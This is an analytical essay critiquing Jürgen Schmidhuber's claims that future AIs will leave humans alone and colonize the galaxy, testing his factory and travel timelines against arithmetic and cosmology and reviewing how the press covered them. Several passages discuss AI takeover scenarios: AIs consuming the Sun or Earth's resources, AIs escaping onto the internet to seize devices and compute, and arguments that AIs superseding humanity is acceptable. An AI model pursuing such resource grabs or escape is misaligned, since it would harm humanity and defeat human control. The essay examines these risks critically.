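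Schmidhuber replies that ants are doing well. He told BCG that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans, and that nobody kills ants just for being less smart. When The Hindu asked whether humans could go the way of the Neanderthals, he said no, because there are still lots of frogs. But he added that humans have exterminated many species by accident, including some they never knew existed. That concedes most of the objection, which is about accidental harm rather than malice. Ants also thrive because they are tiny, breed fast and can live in pavement cracks, whereas humans need farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures.

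Schmidhuber's argument about space has a similar gap. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, as he says, so AIs would lose almost nothing by sparing it. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts the arithmetic but doesn't think it follows that AIs would spare the light. If they surrounded the Sun with collectors and left a gap for Earth, they would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of the light. Yudkowsky compares this to the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then 170 billion dollars. That share is 77 dollars, and Arnault does not give 77 dollars to everyone who would like it. *on eating the sun* (2025) adds that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, so an AI that goes into space for resources may start with the Sun, the resource we depend on most.

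If sparing humans takes few resources, AIs might do it even if they care about us only slightly. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online post, estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, and that keeping Earth livable would slow its growth by closer to a month than a year. The reader therefore put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at around 50 percent, not 99. Schmidhuber's argument gives no reason to expect even slight concern, because it relies on the AIs losing interest in us.

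### Competition, and what he said in 2011

In his essay, Schmidhuber expects AI ecologies in which many kinds of AI, with partly conflicting goals, try to survive through "intense competition and collaboration", rather than the single dominant AI of science fiction. This competition makes restraint harder, because the first robot factories will have to start from Earth, where the nearest material is, and an AI that leaves that material alone risks falling behind one that uses it. Some AIs may stay fascinated with life, as he suggests, but they would have to be strong enough to protect it from the others.

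He had described this kind of selection himself in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), an email interview for the forum LessWrong. He wrote that all attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". In his view, once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, users will give it many different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. Physics and the available resources will then determine which AIs multiply, and the survivors will define "in hindsight" which values are good.

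When asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered, "Low for the next few months." He thought it quite likely that, within the next few decades, an AI of roughly human level would make itself vastly superhuman in hours or days.

One reader replied that anyone who finds such a recipe should therefore not publish it. Another saw a contradiction, because an AI that improves so fast could take over before it had any rivals. Both objections are good. The speed Schmidhuber expected would leave little time for an AI ecology to form.

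The paper on PowerPlay, from the same year, ends with "Words of Caution". Schmidhuber advises against letting a general version loose on the internet, where it might gain control of physical devices and acquire more computing power. He notes that its curiosity "may conflict with human intentions on occasion". These warnings are hard to reconcile with his 2017 statement to Deutsche Telekom that nobody has reason to worry.

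His best reply is that people can teach AIs values. He told The Hindu that children come to share our values because we let them play and explore, and punish them when they burn ants with a magnifying glass. He granted that nobody can prove a smart child, or a smart AI, will always do the right thing. Einstein's parents could not have predicted what he would discover, or that others could use some of it for evil. Teaching could at least make AIs care about humans, which a lack of interest in us cannot do. But it is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, because an AI that sets its own goals may drop the ones it learned from us.

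### Is it OK not to matter?

Schmidhuber thinks we should accept a minor part whether or not AIs spare us. He writes in Scientific American that humans will not play a significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, and adds, "But that's OK." He offers the same consolation as he did at Lake Como, that we are part of the path towards higher complexity. He told Deutsche Telekom that he had been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him, and that he considers this the natural next step for mankind.

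It is fairly easy to accept that other beings will settle distant galaxies, but much harder to accept that humans might die out to make room for them. Schmidhuber does not ask readers of the essay to accept human extinction, but his consolation would apply just as well if it happened.

Some people defend the stronger view. In Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book complained that the book barely mentions his favorite argument for building superintelligence. The closest he found was a question about whether being replaced by something smarter would be a meaningful death for humanity. He also quotes a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares agree that minds from Earth, including superhuman AIs, should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder". They object to rushing into it and dying in the process.

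The two sides disagree more about whether the AI successors we are likely to get would be good than about whether any could be. In a debate with Liron Shapira, a critic of AI development, a writer known as Lumpenspace defended AI superseding humanity and argued that a superintelligence would not fill the universe with paperclips, a stock example of a worthless goal, because that would be boring.

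Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*. They imagine an AI that wants only to consume tasty cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it found and eat that until the end of time. It would understand that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care. The example is silly, but it shows that a machine can explore brilliantly for as long as exploring serves its goal and then stop for good.

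Higher complexity does not settle the question either. In his theory of curiosity, Schmidhuber measures complexity by the length of the shortest description. White noise is as complex as data can be by that measure, and he calls it boring. He would have to say which kind of complexity would make replacing humans worthwhile. His 2011 remark about survivors does not help, because by that standard the cheesecake AI would also be good if it were the only survivor.

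## WIRED2016: AI spreading through the galaxy, and how the press reported it

Schmidhuber's argument that AIs would leave humans alone depends on the AIs going into space, and he has sometimes predicted when this would happen. At WIRED2016, a conference held by the technology magazine in late 2016, he predicted that by 2050 the asteroid belt would hold trillions of robot factories that copy themselves. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reported that he expected AI to colonize the galaxy a few million years later. In 2017 he told The Guardian that it would take "a couple of million years", as Axios (2017) reported, but in two talks that year he said it would take only a few hundred thousand.

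| Occasion | Robot factories | Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED2016 | Trillions in the asteroid belt in 2050 | A few million years later |
| The Guardian, 2017 | – | A couple of million years |
| AI for Good, June 2017 | – | A few hundred thousand years, starting this century |
| TEDxLakeComo, November 2017 | Trillions, no date | A few hundred thousand years |
| Talk for the bank BBVA, November 2024 | No number or date | No date |

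At Lake Como he gave no reason for cutting the time by a factor of about ten.

### Factories, transmitters and radio

In Schmidhuber's scenario, to use the energy and material in space, AIs build a factory that can copy itself using local rock and sunlight. The copy does the same, so the number of factories doubles with every round. Some of the machines travel to other stars and set up transmitters and receivers there. Because an AI is software, a transmitter can then send it as a radio signal, and a computer at the other end can run it. Schmidhuber told the Lake Como audience that the AIs in his lab already travel this way.

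Radio makes the plan sound faster than it is, because a signal is useful only where there is already a receiver, and a machine has to carry the first receiver there at the speed of a spacecraft. TelecomTV's summary of Schmidhuber's AI for Good keynote obscures this when it describes AIs covering the galaxy while "travelling by radio at lightspeed".

Most of these ideas are decades old. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, credits the scientist J. D. Bernal with proposing a self-reproducing spacecraft in 1929. The computer scientist Michael Arbib took up the idea in 1974. He imagined machines that copy themselves each time they have traveled a set distance, so that they spread outward in a sphere without thinning out. In the years between, John von Neumann had worked out the logic of a universal constructor, a machine that can build anything it has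 a description of, including itself.

The physicist Frank Tipler combined many of these ideas in 1980. His "von Neumann probes" would use the resources of each solar system they reached, and could never become obsolete because their owners would radio them instructions for building the latest devices. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's heirs in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a passage that Elon University reproduces, a writer named Platt had earlier imagined robot factories moving to the asteroid belt for cheap minerals and to escape rules on pollution, noise and safety.

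The main difference from Tipler's idea is that Schmidhuber's AIs expand for their own purposes, rather than working for the species that launched them as Tipler's probes do. They also send themselves by radio, not just instructions.

### A trillion factories by 2050

Schmidhuber's numbers imply a growth rate, though he doesn't state it. Going from one factory to a trillion takes about 40 doublings, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. If the first factory starts work in 2040, his date for Omega, the number must double every three months to reach a trillion by 2050. If it started at the end of 2026 instead, each doubling could take about seven months.

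Self-copying can be much faster than that. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes, but their surroundings supply many of their ingredients ready-made. Konrad Zuse, whose 1941 computer is the starting point of Schmidhuber's price trend, called such surroundings the *Rahmen*, or frame. The frame is everything a self-copying machine needs from outside, such as energy, raw materials, tools and finished parts. The machine has to make whatever the frame doesn't supply. Zuse began building an automatic assembly machine as a first step towards one that could copy itself, but gave up in 1974.

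An asteroid can supply rock, metal, sunlight and perhaps ice, but not computer chips, which are among the hardest things to make. A 2016 paper from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 480*, suggests a way around this, starting on the Moon. Rockets would deliver 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment, enough for robots to build roughly the machinery of the 1700s. The robots would use that to build better machinery, and so on, until they reached present-day technology in "just a few decades". Clark estimates that the launches would cost between 1.5 and 4.2 billion dollars.

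Centauri Dreams' *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy* (2017) divides the growth of lunar industry into generations. In the third, the industry makes its own circuit boards but still imports the chips. In the fifth, it makes chips and starts building robots for the asteroid belt. It exports whole industries to the belt only in the sixth, when the machines have "monkey-like" autonomy and run with almost no supervision. Schmidhuber expects the same order, with monkey-level AI coming before anything more ambitious.

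They disagree about the date. Nobody has launched the first load yet, and a few decades from now will be around 2050 or later. By then the plan would have produced one self-sufficient industry, and nearly all of the 40 doublings would still be to come.

Schmidhuber does not say how big his factories are, but material would not be the obstacle if they were small. A trillion factories of 41 tonnes each would use less than a fifty-thousandth of the asteroid belt. If each weighed a million tonnes, a trillion would use about 40 percent of the belt, and "trillions" would soon use it up.

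AI could shorten the schedule, since the 2016 plan did not assume engineering at the speed of today's models. But the factories would still depend on mining, smelting and assembly, and Schmidhuber himself has become cautious about physical work. He said in May 2026 that AI dominates the digital world but "has not yet conquered the physical one", according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026). To reach trillions of factories by 2050, robots would have to learn to run mines and chip plants unaided, and then multiply at a rate no industry has come near.

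### Across the galaxy

The galaxy is an easier target than the asteroid belt, because he allows so much more time for it. The Sun lies about 27,000 light-years from the center, and the main disc reaches about 50,000 light-years out, so the far rim is some 77,000 light-years away. The necessary average speed is then:

- 77,000 light-years ÷ 300,000 years ≈ 26 percent of the speed of light
- 77,000 light-years ÷ 3,000,000 years ≈ 2.6 percent of the speed of light

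The Voyager 1 probe, at 17 kilometers per second, would need about 1.4 billion years.

Going ten times faster takes about a hundred times the energy. Accelerating a 12-tonne seed factory to a quarter of the speed of light would take at least 3.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, or as much as the world uses in three weeks, and the factory would also have to brake. AIs that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could easily supply this energy, because the Sun gives off that much in about a ten-millionth of a second.

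The stops are a bigger problem than the speed. If each probe flies ten light-years, builds new probes and sends them on, reaching the far rim takes 7,700 hops. With 20-year stops, the stops add up to 154,000 years, and the probes have to fly at more than half the speed of light to arrive within 300,000 years. With 40-year stops, the stops alone take more than 300,000 years. If the probes have three million years, 40-year stops raise the necessary speed only from 2.6 to 2.9 percent of the speed of light. Probes that flew 100 light-years at a time would stop far less often, so the shorter figure is possible, but the longer one he gave at WIRED2016 is much safer.

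Tipler concluded that no other intelligent species exist, a claim missing from the Lake Como talk. He reasoned that if machines can cross the galaxy in three million years, a civilization with a head start of only a thousandth of the Earth's age would have finished by now, yet nobody has seen any sign of one. If he is right, the galaxy is free for Schmidhuber's AIs. Another possibility is that intelligent species are common but rarely expand. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) use q for the probability that a civilization at the human stage goes on to expand across the cosmos. The lack of any sign of other civilizations is consistent with either a very rare origin of intelligence or a very small q. Schmidhuber effectively assumes that q is close to one when he says that "of course" AIs will emigrate.

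### The rest of the universe

At Lake Como he went further, saying that the universe is only 13.8 billion years old and will get many times older, so there is plenty of time to reach "all of the visible parts" within the limits of light speed.

This is wrong because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The most distant matter we can see is now about 46 billion light-years away, though it was far closer when it emitted the light now reaching us. A signal leaving Earth today can reach only places that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years, which is (16.5/46)³, or roughly 5 percent, of the visible universe. The philosopher Toby Ord maps such limits in his 2021 paper "The Edges of Our Universe".

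The accelerating expansion of the universe limits every civilization to a finite maximum size, as Olson and Ord note, and the later a civilization starts, the smaller that size is. In his BBVA talk, transcribed by organism.earth, Schmidhuber gave AI "a couple of tens of billions of years" to make the entire cosmos intelligent, because light is so slow. But galaxies that are already out of reach will stay out of reach, no matter how much time the AIs have.

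The galaxies they did reach would be hard to keep together. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why we see no other civilizations, describes how the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other until each is an "island universe". Our group will be entirely separate in about 100 billion years. A civilization could try to gather its galaxies first, but moving them takes fuel. By the paper's estimate, it would have 35 percent of the reachable mass left afterwards, or only 7.7 percent if it had spread at the speed of light.

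So the radio network that Schmidhuber imagines could link the Milky Way, but not the universe. Olson and Ord estimate that an expanding civilization could still reach perhaps thousands of superclusters of galaxies.

### What reporters did with it

Futurism's headline said AI would colonize the galaxy by the 2050s, but the article quotes Schmidhuber as saying that this would happen a few million years after 2050. The headline seems to use the date for the factories instead. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* (2016), a repost dated 9 December, prints the headline just above a summary that says "in a few million years".

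The article asks, "Can AI really do all that?", but answers with examples of image recognition, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, none of which is relevant to factories in space. It supports the forecast itself by presenting Schmidhuber as the best person to predict the next couple of years of AI, which, even if it were true, would not support a forecast about the next few million years.

Afflictor's blog post *In 2050 There Will Be Trillions Of Self-Replicating Robot Factories* was more skeptical. It granted that monkey-level AI and robot factories in space are possible in theory, but said that futurists are "awfully aggressive when it comes to time frames". It also joked that we will get a lot of cool technology before our extinction, though the Schmidhuber quote it includes says only that humans will not play a big role. By contrast, the news report it excerpts says that Schmidhuber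 "should know", citing his 333 peer-reviewed papers and the speech recognition in people's phones, but neither has much to do with how fast robot factories could copy themselves.

His keynote at the AI for Good summit got a similar mix of coverage. TelecomTV's article, dated 8 June 2017, reprints text from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, which was promoting its own event. The program, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit*, had billed the session as "Inspiration for the Future", so the speakers weren't expected to show that their ideas were feasible. IP-Watch's *Summit* is an independent report on the meeting. It quotes Schmidhuber as saying that robots will transcend us in the long run and does not test his claims, but it also reports calls for caution from the World Health Organization and other UN agencies.

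By 2025 Futurism had changed its tone. When Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, said that people would begin colonizing the galaxy in 2030, Wilkins (2025) called this an "extraordinary claim" in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*. Futurism filed the article under "AI hype". Hassabis was predicting when colonization would start, which is a weaker claim than the one Futurism's headline had attributed to Schmidhuber nine years earlier.

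The idea has since spread to rocket companies. In June 2026 Elon Musk presented self-replicating spacecraft as a vision for SpaceX, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (2026). He had said in February that Tesla's robot Optimus would be the first von Neumann machine. Fraga (2026) reports in *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* that in October Musk said Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, may be right that such probes could explore the galaxy by 2100. Even a radio signal sent now will have traveled only 74 light-years by then, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's width.

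### The talk since ChatGPT

In May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, The Guardian published an interview with Schmidhuber under a headline that described the rise of AI as inevitable but nothing to fear. When the Tokyo company Sakana AI made him its chief scientific advisor in September 2026, it described him as "universally recognized" as the father of modern AI and linked to the Guardian article as support. The announcement, Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), also quotes him as saying that the future of intelligence is "not just language" but AI that acts in the physical world.

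That emphasis is the main change between his talks. In the BBVA talk of 2024, the factories come last in a list of things that AIs will build in space, after robots, more AIs and infrastructure. He spent longer on what robots cannot do. When a twelve-year-old named Diego asked what he should study, Schmidhuber told him that no robot can do what a boy his age can do with a football, and advised him to learn to work with his hands. This was a much more modest view of robots than his WIRED2016 forecast.

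Other parts have hardly changed. The biography in *Invited Talk # 1* (Schmidhuber, 2026), for a workshop keynote in April 2026, still includes his plan to build an AI smarter than himself and retire, as well as the number of phones that used LSTM about ten years ago. In May 2026 he spoke on "Modern AI and the Future of the Universe" to a packed hall at an advertising and communications festival in Rovinj, Croatia. He argued, as he had in Lausanne, that the intervals between great leaps in history are getting shorter. The trade publication Media Marketing, which raised no objection to anything he said, wrote that he "almost hypnotized" the audience and was hard to follow at times because his mind was miles ahead of the world.

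On 26 October 2026, Schmidhuber gave a keynote in Tokyo to more than 400 people at a symposium held by his new employer. He again told the story of a talk he gave to an audience of one, a woman who was also the next speaker. Sakana AI (2026) records that he spent much of the keynote on who invented what, especially the work of Japanese researchers such as Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima. He traced neural networks back to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who in 1795 was fitting data with a method that matches a simple two-layer network. Gauss became famous in 1801 for predicting where the asteroid Ceres would reappear after passing behind the Sun, which Schmidhuber described as predicting the next token.
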